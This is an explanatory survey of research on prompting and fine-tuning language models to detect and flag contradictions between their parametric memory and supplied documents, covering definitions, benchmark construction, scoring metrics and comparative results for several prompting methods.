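# Prompting and fine-tuning language models to flag contradictions between their memory and provided documents

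## What counts as a contradiction, and what a useful warning contains

A large language model is a neural network that learns to predict text from a very large body of examples. In the process it absorbs facts, many of which it can later state without consulting anything. For example, given the words "The capital of Hungary is", it will probably continue with "Budapest". A model's *memory* is what it can state from its weights alone. Research papers mostly call this "parametric knowledge", because the weights are the network's parameters. A model can also answer from a *document*, meaning any text in the prompt that it is supposed to use. A user may paste the text in, or a search system may fetch it. Answering with fetched documents is called retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG.

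When a document supports one answer and the model's memory supports another, the model often gives one without mentioning the other, so the reader cannot tell that they conflict. Researchers have tried to make models report the disagreement by instructing them to check for it, fine-tuning them on examples of checking, or building a separate detector and passing its signal to the model. Each method requires a definition of the disagreement and a standard for reporting it well.

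### Why memory and documents diverge

Sometimes a document correctly contradicts a model's memory because the facts changed after training ended. *Memory vs. Context?* (Fouilhé, Asher and Muller, 2026) gives the example of Argentina's men, who were football world champions from 2022 until Spain beat them in the 2026 final. A model whose training text predates that match still has Argentina as champion in its memory. *That's Deprecated!* (Bae, Churchwell and colleagues, 2025) describes a programming library whose maintainers retire a function after the model's training has finished. If a user pastes in the new manual, it contradicts what the model learned.

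In other cases the document is wrong. Web pages contain errors, and an attacker can plant false text where a search system will find it. *Knowledge Conflicts for LLMs* (Xu, Qi and colleagues, 2024), a survey of the field, treats outdated memory and false documents as the two main causes of contradictions, and says existing remedies are weak because they fail to distinguish between them. A rule such as "always trust the document" corrects outdated memory but makes false documents more dangerous. *ConflictBank* (2024), a collection of test cases, adds another cause, which is words with several meanings. In those cases the document and the memory may both be correct because they are about different things.

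How often a model's memory or the retrieved documents are wrong depends heavily on the setting. In a test on housing statutes in *Don't Pick a Winner* (2026), the models' unaided answers were wrong 60% of the time while the retrieved legal text was right but incomplete. In another of its tests, the models' memory was correct on about 40% of questions, and the retrieved material was missing, wrong or contradictory. No fixed preference for memory or documents would work in both settings.

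### A definition

Bae and colleagues give the cleanest formal version. Let $M$ be a model and $q$ a question. The model's *closed-book answer* is what it produces from the question alone:

$$a_{\text{memory}} = M(q)$$

A *context-memory conflict* exists when a document $c$ contains information incompatible with the model's answer from memory to a given question. In practice, this means that $c$ supports a different answer, $a_{\text{document}}$, and the two cannot both be right. For example, "Budapest" and "Vienna" would conflict as answers to a question about the capital of Hungary, but the difference between "New York" and "New York City" would not normally count as a conflict.

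This definition does not require either source to be true, and Bae and colleagues are explicit that neither counts as correct merely because of where it comes from. Whether a document counts as a contradiction also varies by model. For example, a page about the 2026 final conflicts with the memory of a model trained in 2025 and agrees with that of one trained afterwards. The model must also have a relevant memory. When Fouilhé and colleagues tested 31 models on simple contradictory prompts, some small ones appeared to follow the prompt because they almost never gave the remembered answer to questions about who wrote a book. The same models got none of those questions right when the prompt contained no contradiction, so they had no stored answer for it to contradict.

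The survey by Xu and colleagues distinguishes this kind of conflict, called context-memory conflict, from two others, using the question of which country has won the most football World Cups. In a context-memory conflict, a retrieved passage names Italy, with four titles, while the model answers Brazil, with five. In an inter-context conflict, two retrieved passages name different countries. In an intra-memory conflict, the model's own answers differ, such as Brazil for one wording of the question and Argentina for another.

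There is a growing literature on contradictions between documents. *Large Language Models in Resolving Contextual Knowledge Conflicts* (2026), for instance, covers six types in 5,781 test cases and finds that models tend to favour whichever evidence comes first. A model can check for these contradictions by comparing the documents it was given. In a context-memory conflict, however, it has to supply one side from memory while the document is in its context.

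Chen, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Does RAG Know When Retrieval Is Wrong?*, describe this difficulty using probabilities. Let $P(a \mid q)$ be the probability that the model gives answer $a$ to the question alone, and $P(a \mid q, c)$ the probability once the document is present. The conflict is the gap between the two distributions. Measuring it directly requires the model's internal probabilities, which companies that sell access to closed models mostly do not provide, so Chen and colleagues have the model write out both answers. They concede that an answer "from memory" written with the document in view is not the same as a closed-book answer, since the document may have influenced it. The same caution applies to any prompt that asks a model to compare a text with its memory.

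Inconsistency within a model's memory also makes contradictions harder to identify. The memory can't be seen directly, and if it holds two answers to a question, it is unclear which one to compare with the document. *Where Knowledge Collides* (2026) attributes this inconsistency mainly to conflicting statements in the training data. The survey adds the randomness with which models pick their words as a cause, and cites a finding that even GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, was inconsistent on 13% of a set of commonsense questions.

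Researchers have used both loose and strict tests of what a model believes. In *Resolving Knowledge Conflicts in Large Language Models*, Wang, Feng and colleagues (2023) treated the model's single most likely answer as its memory. They checked this shortcut on 600 questions by sampling three more answers to each with more randomness. Of these, 25% matched the first answer exactly and another 65% were synonyms, so the shortcut seems reasonable for the facts in their set. However, those facts were about things the model itself had listed, and GPT-4's inconsistency was worst on uncommon knowledge. Sun, Bai and Dredze (2025), in *Task Matters*, credit a model with a belief only if it takes the same side under every paraphrase of the question and also rejects the alternative, because a model asked "Is it true that…?" tends to agree with whatever follows. This stricter filter leaves fewer but more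 trustworthy test cases.

### Flagging and resolving

A model *flags* a conflict when it states explicitly that the document contradicts its memory, and resolves the conflict when it settles on an answer. It can do either without the other, and an accuracy score measures only the answer.

Chen and colleagues use the question of whether knuckle cracking causes arthritis. Suppose the retrieved page repeats the myth that it does. A model that answers "yes" has adopted the page's error. If it answers "no", it may have detected the conflict, or it may have ignored the page and answered from its training. The answer is correct in both cases, but the reader doesn't learn that the page is wrong. A model can also say that the page contradicts medical knowledge and still answer "yes".

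A model that knows the right fact may still fail to flag a contradiction. *Knowing but Not Correcting* (2026) defines correction suppression as a failure in which the model corrects a false claim presented alone but goes along with the same claim when it appears inside a routine task, such as writing something in a fixed format.

$$M(p) = \text{correction} \quad\text{and}\quad M(\mathcal{C} \oplus p) = \text{compliance}$$

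The failure is common on the benchmark, which has 300 false premises, each in up to ten task wordings. The false claim is part of the user's request, which also includes an instruction that discourages unsolicited comments, so the setup differs somewhat from one where the claim comes from a fetched document. Still, the results show that a model's silence about a false claim is poor evidence that it doesn't know the claim is false.

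Training a model to choose the correct source doesn't remove the need to flag contradictions, partly because the correct choice depends on what the user wants. Sun and colleagues built the same contradictions into five kinds of task. Copying a sentence out of a passage requires no outside knowledge, and a question about the passage calls for the passage's answer, true or false. Another kind calls for memory alone, and in the remaining two the right response gives both answers and explains the contradiction. Telling a model which source to use doesn't reliably make it do so. When instructed to answer from memory, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 89.2% if the accompanying passage agreed with its memory, 71.8% if the passage contained an implausible contradiction, and 33.7% if the contradiction was plausible. The plausible contradictions, which lowered the score most, are also the ones a reader is least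 likely to catch without help.

*Don't Pick a Winner* takes flags into account by measuring the share of "unwarned wrong answers". For each question, its system estimates how reliable the document is and how confident the model is, and shows both sources when it cannot decide between them. On test records with a wrong retrieved fact, unwarned wrong answers fell from 69.2% to 11.1% with the model Qwen and from 26.4% to 14.1% with Llama. A system that warned about everything would bring this share to zero, so the measure needs to be accompanied by a count of false alarms.

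### What a warning should contain

Most later work refers back to the standard set by Wang and colleagues. They say a model should notice when a document contradicts its memory, identify the specific information in conflict, and give both the document's answer and its own. They want both answers because the choice belongs to the user. New facts are a reason to choose the document, and suspected tampering is a reason to choose the model's memory, while matters of opinion may have no correct answer.

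A useful warning identifies the sentence in dispute and gives both the document's answer and the model's. If the model warns only that "this document conflicts with what I know," the reader of a ten-page report has to search all ten pages for the conflict. Seeing both answers gives the reader something specific to look up. Knowing the location also helps the reader tell whether the conflict matters, because a document can be wrong about a point that has no bearing on the question.

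Wang and colleagues turned the demands into three tests. To test noticing, they give the model one passage and have it answer yes or no to "Does the given context conflict with what you know?" To test locating, they give it a passage and a question, and ask whether the passage conflicts with its knowledge on that question. To test giving both answers, they ask for the document's answer and the model's own closed-book answer together.

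### How researchers make test cases

Natural contradictions are hard to collect because the researcher has to know what is in the model's memory. Wang and colleagues therefore had the model write that out itself. They prompted a language model for 20 domains, such as computer science, then for 10 fields in each domain and 50 entities (people, things, concepts) in each field. Removing duplicates left 9,083 entities. For each one, they asked the model under test for about 50 words of context, with no document in the prompt, and treated the result as its memory.

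Then they altered the passage by one of two methods. In *entity substitution*, a name-recognition program found a person, organisation, place, date or number in the text, and the researchers replaced every occurrence of it with another item of the same type from the same domain. This worked for 3,080 passages. The other 6,003 contained nothing suitable, so the researchers used *entity shuffling*, which replaces the subject of the whole passage with another from the same domain. One passage correctly described Pareto optimality, the state in which nobody can become better off without someone else becoming worse off. After shuffling, it gave the same description under the name "trade balance", which is really the difference between a country's exports and imports.

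The mix of methods for altering text varies widely by subject. History has 449 substitutions and 2 shuffled passages, while computer science has 60 and 420. Models detect shuffled passages more easily, so differences between subjects on this set partly reflect how the text was altered.

For the locating test, a model wrote two questions about each altered passage, one whose answer is the altered item and one about something else. Each question is paired with both the original and the altered passage, and the correct answer is "yes" only when the question about the altered item is paired with the altered passage.

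Five people checked the material and found a perfectly clear conflict in 96% of the noticing cases and 83.5% of the locating cases. Their agreement was moderate, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.51 (0 is chance level and 1 is perfect). Altering a fact does not create a contradiction if the original fact was not unique. For example, a company can have several chief scientists, so a new name in that role contradicts nothing. About one locating case in six was not perfectly clear to human readers, so a model's score on that test is only approximate, even if it is reported with decimals.

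The larger weakness is that these are word-level edits with random replacements. Errors in real documents are less mechanical, and an edited passage may read oddly enough to reveal the edit. Sun and colleagues partly address this by grading contradictions for plausibility. For example, if a model answers from memory that a boulder made the grooves on Mars's moon Phobos, the plausible passage attributes them to the pull of Mars's gravity and the implausible one attributes them to a dance party. The plausible passages come from existing collections of questions with more than one documented answer, and a language model rewrites text to make the implausible ones.

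### Scoring the flags

Three numbers recur in reports of how well a model flags conflicts. *Precision* is the share of its flags that are right. *Recall* is the share of real conflicts that it flags. *F1* is the harmonic mean of the two, an average that stays low if either one is low:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

In an invented example, 10 of 20 documents contradict the model's memory. The model flags 8 documents, and 6 of those flags are right. Its precision is 6/8, or 0.75. Its recall is 6/10, or 0.60, because it missed four conflicts. Its F1 is 0.67. The *false-alarm rate*, the share of conflict-free documents that the model wrongly flags, is 2/10, or 0.20.

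A model that flags all 20 documents without reading them has a precision of 0.50, a recall of 1.00, and an F1 that is also 0.67. The two models have the same F1, and only precision and the false-alarm rate show that this one is useless. On the locating test of Wang and colleagues, where one case in four is positive, flagging everything would give an F1 of 0.40.

Precision also depends on how common conflicts are. In many test sets, half the documents contradict the model's memory, but the share may be much lower in ordinary use. If the first model kept its recall and false-alarm rate on 1,000 documents, 50 of them with conflicts, it would raise 30 correct flags and 190 false ones, and its precision would drop from 0.75 to about 0.14.

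## Asking the model in a single prompt whether a document contradicts it

The simplest way to get a model to flag a contradiction is to ask it to. How much asking helps depends on what models do without being asked, which several experiments measured in 2026.

### When nobody asks

*Knowing but Not Correcting* reports the most striking numbers, from eight models, although its false claims appear in the user's request rather than in a document. One false claim is that Tesla launched the Model S in 2008, four years before it did. When the researchers asked about the car's features with no other instructions, DeepSeek-V3.2 corrected the date and explained that 2008 was the year of Tesla's first car, the Roadster. They then said the text was for a literature review, asked for formal prose in LaTeX (a typesetting format), and told the model to keep to exactly what they had outlined. This time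 it wrote that the Model S prototype made its public debut in 2008.

The models corrected between 80% and 99% of the false claims when shown the claims by themselves. The suppression rate is the share of those corrected claims that a model then treated as fact inside a task. It ranged from 19.3% for Qwen3.5-Plus to 89.6% for GPT-5.1 and was above 80% for four of the eight models.

These suppression rates are worst-case figures, because the researchers counted a claim as suppressed if the model accepted it under any of the task wordings. The rate was 89.6% for GPT-5.1 and 31.0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. In a separate experiment that scored each claim once, with every part of the task wording present, GPT-5.1 accepted 30.0% of the claims and Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted 4.0%. Someone who makes a single request will probably see rates closer to these lower figures, although DeepSeek-V3.2 still accepted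 60.0% of the claims in that experiment.

The same experiment added the parts of the task wording one at a time. Saying who the user was and what the text was for changed the share of false claims accepted by only 0.4 percentage points on average across six models. A length limit added 8.9 points, and a mild hint to leave out extra commentary added 10.1. Lack of space doesn't seem to explain these increases, since in a further test Gemini 3 Flash accepted more false claims with a limit of 3,000 words (39.5%) than with a limit of 50 (29.3%). Telling the model that it need not verify the basics had a much larger effect on some models. GPT-5.1 went from accepting 18.3% of the false claims to 61.0%, and Gemini 3 Flash from 29.0% to 84.0%, while two other models moved by less than ten points. That prompt also differed from the previous one in a few other phrases, which may explain part of the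 increase.

Luo, Rath and colleagues (2026), in *Choosing a Side is not Enough*, put the false claim in a document. They started from difficult multiple-choice questions in psychology, economics and health, and kept the 86 that all five of their models answered correctly at least 80% of the time, which shows that the models had the knowledge to object. For each question, a language model wrote a document supporting a plausible wrong answer. The five models read an encyclopedia-style version of it, chose an answer, and justified their choice in two to four sentences.

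Every prompt in these questions and two older test sets contained a conflict, and about a third of the responses flagged it. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 flagged conflicts most often, well ahead of the other four models. Flagging was correlated with keeping the right answer. The most common failure was to adopt the document's answer without mentioning the conflict, but some responses, especially from Gemini and Qwen models, pointed out the contradiction and still adopted the false answer.

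Three of the five models (Gemini 3.5 Flash, Qwen3.6-27B and DeepSeek V4 Pro) flagged the conflict substantially more often in their reasoning than in the justification they gave the user. Claude Sonnet 5 flagged it far more often in its justification than in its reasoning. Chat interfaces often hide the reasoning, so users may miss conflicts that are flagged only there.

Luo and colleagues also embedded the documents in realistic requests, such as drafting an official leaflet or updating personal notes. Without being asked to look for conflicts, the models flagged nearly all of them in the least plausible documents but about 25% in the most plausible ones, where readers most need a warning. The models themselves, rather than experts in the three subjects, scored the documents' plausibility, but the trend agrees with Sun and colleagues' findings on plausible contradictions.

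Luo and colleagues used no system prompt (standing instructions placed ahead of the user's message), and they leave open how much a better prompt would help. Other experiments suggest that prompting helps unevenly. *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026), a study of false statements in users' messages, found that models object less often when a request for information happens to contain a false statement than when the user asks them to verify it. When they do object to a statement in a request for information, they tend to mix the correction with agreement, which makes it easy to miss. *Knowing but Not Correcting* tested 134 claims that Qwen3.5-9B had corrected when they appeared alone but accepted inside a task. With an explicit fact-checking instruction added to the system prompt, the model corrected 20.5% of them. On the same claims, the instruction did not help Llama 3.1 8B, which corrected 39.6%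 without it and 38.1% with it. A general reminder to check facts competes with whatever else the model was asked to do. Asking directly about the document avoids this because checking is then the task itself.

### The direct question and its variants

The simplest prompt Wang and colleagues tested is the passage followed by "Does the information above conflict with what you know? Yes/No". Researchers call this *zero-shot* prompting because the prompt contains no worked examples. The other methods they compared all keep the question and add something to it.

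*Few-shot* prompting adds examples with answers to the prompt. Wang and colleagues used four, balanced between passages with and without a conflict, and drawn from different fields and both methods of altering text. The examples give the answer without the reasoning behind it. One describes acetone as a white crystalline solid and the simplest amide derived from acetic acid, which is really a description of acetamide, and gives the answer "Yes".

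*Chain-of-thought* prompting adds the reasoning to the examples. The acetone example now goes through the passage claim by claim. Acetone is an organic compound, as the passage says, but it is a ketone, not an amide, and a colourless liquid, not a white solid. The example then counts the inconsistencies and answers "Yes" because there is at least one. The model imitates this, so it writes down what it remembers about each claim before giving a verdict.

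*Generated knowledge* prompting uses two requests. In the first, the model writes from memory about the main subject of the passage. In the second, it is given that text alongside the passage and asked whether the two conflict. In the version Wang and colleagues used, the first request includes the passage, so the model writes from memory with the passage already in its context.

In *self-ask* prompting, the model generates follow-up questions and answers them. For the acetone passage, the first question is "What is acetone?" and the second is whether that answer directly contradicts the passage. In *break-down* prompting, the model judges each sentence of the passage separately and then combines the verdicts. This is meant to keep the model from missing a single false sentence among several true ones.

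For the last addition, *self-consistency*, the researchers ran the unchanged prompt five times with some randomness in the choice of words and took the most common verdict. This makes the model generate about five times as much text, and it can help only if the right verdict is already the most frequent one.

### What GPT-3.5 noticed

In 2023, Wang and colleagues tested all of these on GPT-3.5, the model then behind ChatGPT. The results are dated, but they still offer a clear comparison of the methods on one task.

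| Method | Recall | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 0.144 | 0.999 | 0.251 |
| Few-shot | 0.351 | 0.999 | 0.520 |
| Generated knowledge, with voting | 0.475 | 0.999 | 0.644 |
| Self-ask | 0.486 | 0.995 | 0.653 |
| Chain-of-thought | 0.639 | 0.998 | 0.779 |
| Chain-of-thought, with voting | 0.644 | 0.998 | 0.783 |
| Break-down | 0.693 | 0.863 | 0.768 |

With the plain question, GPT-3.5 almost never raised a false alarm but missed about six conflicts in seven. Wang and colleagues describe this as a tendency to declare "no conflict". A "yes" is therefore almost always right, but a "no" only lowers the chance of a conflict from 50%, the share of their passages that contain one, to 46%. With chain-of-thought prompting, a "no" lowers it to 27%, which is still too high to skip checking the document.

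Having the model write out its reasoning helped more than showing it examples of correct verdicts. Recall rose from 0.144 to 0.351 with the examples, and to 0.639 when the examples included reasoning. Voting over five samples added another 0.005 to recall but took several times as much compute. A four-step procedure that Wang and colleagues designed for this task had an F1 of 0.802, slightly higher than any method in the table.

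Break-down prompting found more conflicts than chain-of-thought, but it raises so many false alarms that it is much less useful than its F1 suggests. On these figures, it wrongly flags about 11% of the unaltered passages, compared with about 0.1% for chain-of-thought. In the same example of 1,000 documents, 50 of which contain a conflict, break-down prompting would correctly flag about 35 documents and wrongly flag over 100, while chain-of-thought would correctly flag about 32 and wrongly flag perhaps one.

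Even the high precision is partly a product of the test. The same model had written the conflict-free passages from memory, so it rarely flagged them as contradictions. A real document contains many true statements that the model would word differently, recalls only partly or never learned, so false alarms are much more likely. Measured recall may also be slightly too low, because the researchers accepted only answers that followed the requested format.

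The leaning towards "no conflict" also varies with the test data. When Wang and colleagues tested chain-of-thought prompting on two-step questions about celebrities, with one of the intermediate answers replaced, recall was 0.995 and precision 0.795. The model caught nearly every conflict but also flagged about a quarter of the sound cases. On a set of 350 contested situations, where the "conflict" was an opinion opposed to the model's own, precision was 0.98 and recall 0.78. Anyone relying on such a prompt would have to measure both precision and recall on their own kind of document.

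The responses to a passage that gives "trade balance" the definition of Pareto optimality show how the method fails. With chain-of-thought prompting, GPT-3.5 began with "Based on my knowledge" and then copied the passage's definition almost word for word. It counted zero inconsistencies and answered "No". Break-down prompting failed in the same way, as the model presented each sentence of the passage as something it knew. In both cases the model repeated the document as if recalling it, which is the problem that Chen and colleagues warned of.

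One of the five chain-of-thought samples recalled what a trade balance is, counted two inconsistencies, and answered "Yes". The other four repeated the passage, so the majority answer was wrong. With self-ask prompting, the model recalled the right definition but concluded that it did not contradict the passage because the term "refers to different concepts" in the two texts. So a model can fail to recall the fact, or recall it and misjudge the comparison, and a bare "no" doesn't show which happened.

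Models have improved greatly since GPT-3.5, so a recall of 0.144 is not a reliable forecast for a current model. Wang and colleagues tested GPT-4 only on the task of giving both answers, because of cost. A direct question still doesn't always bring out the objection. Luo and colleagues found cases where a model rated a false document as fully plausible when asked about it directly, but raised the conflict when asked to use the document for something.

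### How much the wording matters

Wang and colleagues also put the question in four different ways. The table gives the F1 for each.

| Question | Chain-of-thought | Few-shot |
|---|---|---|
| Does the given context conflict with what you know? | 0.805 | 0.529 |
| Does the provided information contradict your existing knowledge? | 0.795 | 0.529 |
| Is the given information consistent with what you know? | 0.784 | 0.734 |
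| Based on your knowledge, is there anything wrong with the given information? | 0.810 | 0.616 |

The standard deviation of F1 across the four wordings is 0.084 for few-shot prompting and 0.010 for chain-of-thought. The wording hardly matters when the model has to go through the claims first. Without that step, rewording the question can change F1 by 0.2, more than the difference between some of the methods.

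The third wording reverses the answers, so a model that detects a conflict must say "no". Part of the bias may be a tendency to say "no", which would produce flags under this wording instead of suppressing them. That would explain why F1 rose from 0.529 to 0.734. But Wang and colleagues give only the F1 for this comparison, and the same rise could come from the model detecting conflicts more accurately. Asking the question both ways on a sample of documents, and measuring precision and recall separately, would show which explanation is right for a given model.

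Instructions that accompany the check have larger effects. In *FutureBench*, Lai and Huang (2026) studied a prompt called Verify, which tells the model to check whether a passage is relevant, sufficient and internally consistent, and to use it as the "primary basis" for the answer. They compared it with a baseline prompt that tells the model to give the answer it believes is correct if the passage contradicts that answer. Both prompts allow only a final answer without explanation, so the experiment measures which answer the model adopts, not whether it flags anything.

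On 1,827 questions about events from before the models' training ended, Verify made all five models adopt false answers from the passages more often, by 6.0 to 53.2 percentage points. OpenAI's o4-mini had the largest increase, from 33.9% to 87.0%. When asked whom Joe Biden nominated as health secretary in December 2020, with a false passage in the prompt, o4-mini answered correctly under the baseline but gave the planted name, Julian Castro, under Verify.

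The check in the Verify prompt is probably not why models adopt more false answers under it. On 902 questions about later events, Lai and Huang tried a prompt that gives the passage priority but asks for no check. All five models in that comparison adopted more false answers with this prompt than under the baseline, and fewer under Verify than with this prompt. For o4-mini, the rates were 82.3% under the baseline, 97.3% with passage priority alone and 95.6% under Verify. The prompts also differ in other wording, so the comparison doesn't cleanly isolate the effect of either the priority instruction or the check. But the result fits what the check covers. A well-written falsehood is relevant, sufficient and consistent with itself, so only a comparison with outside knowledge can expose it. Verify does allow the model to use its own knowledge against "obvious contradictions", but evidently that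 was not enough.

Lai and Huang reversed the priority with a prompt that warned of misleading passages and put the model's own knowledge first. This recovered between 82.5% and 98.9% of the correct answers that Verify had displaced, but it is a poor general remedy for anyone whose documents are newer than the model. For flagging, it is better to ask the model to compare the document with its memory without telling it which source to trust, since a flag is meant to let the reader decide.

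The wording of the false claim also matters. In *It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It*, Du, Kümpel and colleagues (2026) tested whether 18 models accepted 3,462 false facts, each phrased in 19 ways. The models accepted claims more often than average when they were phrased as commands ("Remember that London is the capital of France"), in formal language or with an appeal to authority. They accepted them less often when the wording expressed doubt or reported what somebody else believes. These were single statements by a user, and the models were fairly small (1 to 30 billion parameters). *Pushback in a Haystack* similarly found that models object less to a false statement attributed to a textbook than to one attributed to a friend. Reference works and official notices are formal and carry authority, so a checking prompt tuned on casual text may do worse on the documents that people paste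 in.

### Facts the model does not hold

Wang and colleagues altered texts that the model itself had written, and Luo and colleagues discarded every question that their models could not reliably answer. Both studies therefore measured whether models flag contradictions when they have the relevant knowledge. In *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input*, Kochelka, Papáček and colleagues (2026) instead chose material that models have little knowledge of.

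The researchers took Wikipedia-based questions and answers about Czech and Slovak local matters and converted them into short records with a subject, a relation and an object. They made counterfactual records by substituting entities in the true ones, and fictional records by inserting invented entities. This gave 2,847 items. Nine open-weight models (whose weights anyone can download) then labeled each item as factual, counterfactual or fictional. The researchers asked about each item five times and took the most frequent label.

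Accuracy ranged from 33.1% to 54.2%, and random guessing would score about 33%. The three smallest models scored 33% to 36%, so they either had hardly any relevant knowledge or couldn't apply it to this question. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b scored highest. Sorting into three classes is harder than answering yes or no, and the researchers had turned the models' reasoning off or down to save time, so the models might do better with more reasoning. Still, models with over 100 billion parameters got nearly half of the items wrong.

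The models erred in different directions. Gemma 4 E2B, a small model from Google, labeled 94% of the items factual when only 36% were, which resembles GPT-3.5's tendency to answer "no conflict". Tiny Aya, another small model, labeled 78% of them fictional. Gemma 4 31B gave the same label in all five runs for 98.5% of the items but was right on only 52.8%. Voting over repeated samples can't correct errors this consistent, and the consistency is not evidence that the labels are correct.

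Kochelka and colleagues mainly studied whether models make more mistakes when they turn information that contradicts their memory into text. They had the same nine models write each record as one or two sentences, and had another model, Kimi K3, score the text's faithfulness to the data from 1 to 5. Counterfactual records scored only 0.049 lower than factual ones. A second judge, DeepSeek V4 Pro Preview, put the difference at 0.177, but its scores agreed less well with human ratings.

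The nine models could not have flagged false data without breaking their instructions, which were to use only the facts given and to output nothing but the sentences. The researchers then ran the whole task again with an added paragraph, which they call a conflict-acknowledgement prompt. It warned the models that some inputs contradict common knowledge and told them to treat every record as authoritative even if it looked false. Despite its name, it also forbade them to correct, hedge, refuse or add a disclaimer. The average score changed by 0.012, and nearly half of the texts were identical in both runs. The experiment shows that the models already wrote out counterfactual data faithfully without the added paragraph, but it did not test what they would have reported if asked.

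Models still objected in a few cases. When a record dated the Battle of White Mountain to 2013, Llama 4 Scout silently corrected the year to 1620, which would leave a reader unaware that the source was wrong. It explicitly flagged 1848 as the wrong release date for an album by the singer Karel Kryl, because he had not yet been born. His date of birth was enough to rule out the claim, so the model needed no knowledge of the album.

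For most obscure facts there is no such shortcut, and a model cannot flag a contradiction with a fact it has not learned. Its "no" to the direct question is then correct, because it has no memory for the document to contradict. The person who asked will still take that "no" as reassurance about the document. The yes-or-no format makes this worse because the model cannot answer "I have nothing to compare this with".

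Lai and Huang's test shows how to tell whether a model that answers "no" knows the subject or has no memory to compare with the passage. Before showing any passage, they asked the model each question alone and required it to abstain if it didn't know. GPT-5.1 correctly answered 1,422 of 1,825 questions about earlier events. For events after their training ended, the six models answered only between 1.3% and 10.0% of questions correctly, so a verdict of "no conflict" would have given the user almost no information about the passage.

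## Breaking the check into steps

On the trade-balance passage, GPT-3.5 either repeated the false definition as its own knowledge or gave the right one and missed the contradiction. Several research groups have tried to prevent both errors by splitting the check into steps. The model first writes down the relevant information from memory and the document's version of it, then compares the two.

### Four steps for noticing a conflict

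Wang and colleagues designed a prompt with four instructions:

1. Write down some knowledge about the main subject of the passage.
2. Find the sentences in the passage that this knowledge can verify.
3. Decide for each of these sentences whether it conflicts with the written knowledge.
4. Decide whether the remaining sentences conflict with anything else the model knows.

From the second step on, the model must give reasons for its verdicts. In the prompt's worked example, which uses the false description of acetone, the written knowledge describes acetone as a colourless, flammable liquid used in paints and nail polish removers. This contradicts the sentence calling it a white crystalline solid. The written knowledge doesn't mention acetone's chemical family, so the model leaves the sentence calling acetone an amide until the last step, when it draws on the rest of its memory.

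Given the trade-balance passage, GPT-3.5 first wrote that a trade balance is the difference between the value of a country's exports and imports, then discussed surpluses, deficits and currency values. It compared the passage's first sentence with this text, found that the two definitions differed, and answered "yes". In the last step, it also rejected the second sentence, which was about the efficient allocation of resources.

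The order of the steps probably helped. Chain-of-thought prompting has the model go through the passage's claims after the words "Based on my knowledge", and the easiest way to continue is to repeat the claim. A request for general knowledge about trade balances gives the model no claim to repeat. But the order can't be the whole explanation, because generated knowledge prompting also starts with the model writing about the subject, and the model still answered "no" on this passage in all five samples. Wang and colleagues give only the verdicts for those samples, so the model could have gone wrong in recalling the facts or in comparing them with the passage. Unlike generated knowledge prompting, the four-step prompt also forces the model to compare a particular sentence with a particular piece of the knowledge it wrote down.

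On the full test, the four-step procedure had a recall of 0.728 and an F1 of 0.802. Chain-of-thought prompting with voting, the best of the standard methods, had a recall of 0.644 and an F1 of 0.783. However, the four-step procedure had lower precision, at 0.893 compared with 0.998. On these figures, it wrongly flags about 9% of unaltered passages, compared with about 0.1% for chain-of-thought. In a set of 1,000 documents, 50 of which contain a conflict, the four-step procedure would find about 36 conflicts and raise over 80 false alarms, while chain-of-thought would find about 32 and raise about one. Chain-of-thought is the better choice for screening documents that are mostly sound. The four steps make more sense when a document is already under suspicion and missing a conflict would be worse than raising a false alarm.

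Judging each sentence separately gives the model more chances to raise a false alarm, which probably explains why break-down prompting has the same weakness. If the model wrongly rejects a share $e$ of true sentences, and its errors are independent, the chance of a false alarm on a sound document of $n$ sentences is

$$1 - (1 - e)^n$$

With an error rate of 3% per sentence, the chance of at least one error is about 9% for three sentences and 95% for a hundred. Real errors are not fully independent, so the true figure for a long document would be lower. Still, the passages in this test were only about 50 words long, so its false-alarm rates are probably lower than they would be for a ten-page report.

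### Locating the disputed fact

Wang and colleagues adapted the steps for the locating test, in which the model must decide whether a passage conflicts with its knowledge on one particular question. The model first answers the question from memory, ignoring the passage. It then looks for sentences in the passage that answer the question, extracts their answer, and compares the two answers. If no sentence answers the question, it reports no conflict.

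| Method | Recall | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 0.151 | 0.615 | 0.242 |
| Break-down | 0.413 | 0.614 | 0.494 |
| Generated knowledge, with voting | 0.499 | 0.508 | 0.504 |
| Chain-of-thought, with voting | 0.367 | 0.875 | 0.517 |
| Chain-of-thought | 0.375 | 0.843 | 0.519 |
| Adapted steps | 0.426 | 0.718 | 0.535 |
| Few-shot | 0.860 | 0.395 | 0.541 |
| Self-ask | 0.474 | 0.898 | 0.621 |

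The adapted steps reached an F1 of 0.535, well behind self-ask prompting and not far above the 0.40 from flagging everything. Few-shot prompting scored about the same as the steps. It caught 86% of the conflicts but, on these figures, wrongly flagged about 44% of the conflict-free cases, compared with about 6% for the steps and about 2% for self-ask.

Self-ask prompting uses nearly the same steps as the adapted method, but it asks for the passage's answer first, then the model's own answer, and then whether the two contradict each other. Starting with the memory answer therefore gave no visible advantage on this test. The adapted steps did better on the trade-balance passage, which Wang and colleagues paired with the question of which economic state leaves nobody able to gain without someone else losing. All five chain-of-thought samples gave "trade balance" as both the passage's answer and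 the model's own. With self-ask, the model gave "trade balance" from the passage and "Pareto efficiency" from memory, but said that the two did not contradict each other. The model both recalled the right term and recognised the conflict only with the adapted steps, though a well-chosen example can make a method look better than it is on average.

The wording of the question mattered as much as the design of the steps. Across four wordings, chain-of-thought prompting's F1 on this test ranged from 0.546 to 0.671. Asking whether the information is consistent with what the model knows scored highest, above self-ask's 0.621 and far above the adapted steps. After a long search for a better prompt, Wang and colleagues concluded that instructions may be of limited use for locating a conflict. Their evidence comes from GPT-3.5, and some of the shortfall is due to test cases that people also found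 unclear.

### Context-Driven Decomposition

Chen and colleagues developed a five-step prompt called Context-Driven Decomposition. The model:

1. extracts the answer that the document implies,
2. states its own answer from memory,
3. compares the two,
4. if they conflict, isolates the premises responsible and judges whether they violate established history or science,
5. resolves the conflict and gives the most reliable answer.

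Given the page that claims knuckle cracking causes arthritis, the model would write "yes" as the page's answer and "no" as the answer from memory, note that they differ, single out the page's claim, and weigh it against medical knowledge before answering. A reader who sees all five steps gets nearly everything a useful warning should contain. However, the prompt has the model put its final answer in tags, and software that displays only the tagged part would hide the conflict. Chen and colleagues scored only the final answers, so their results don't include precision or recall for flags.

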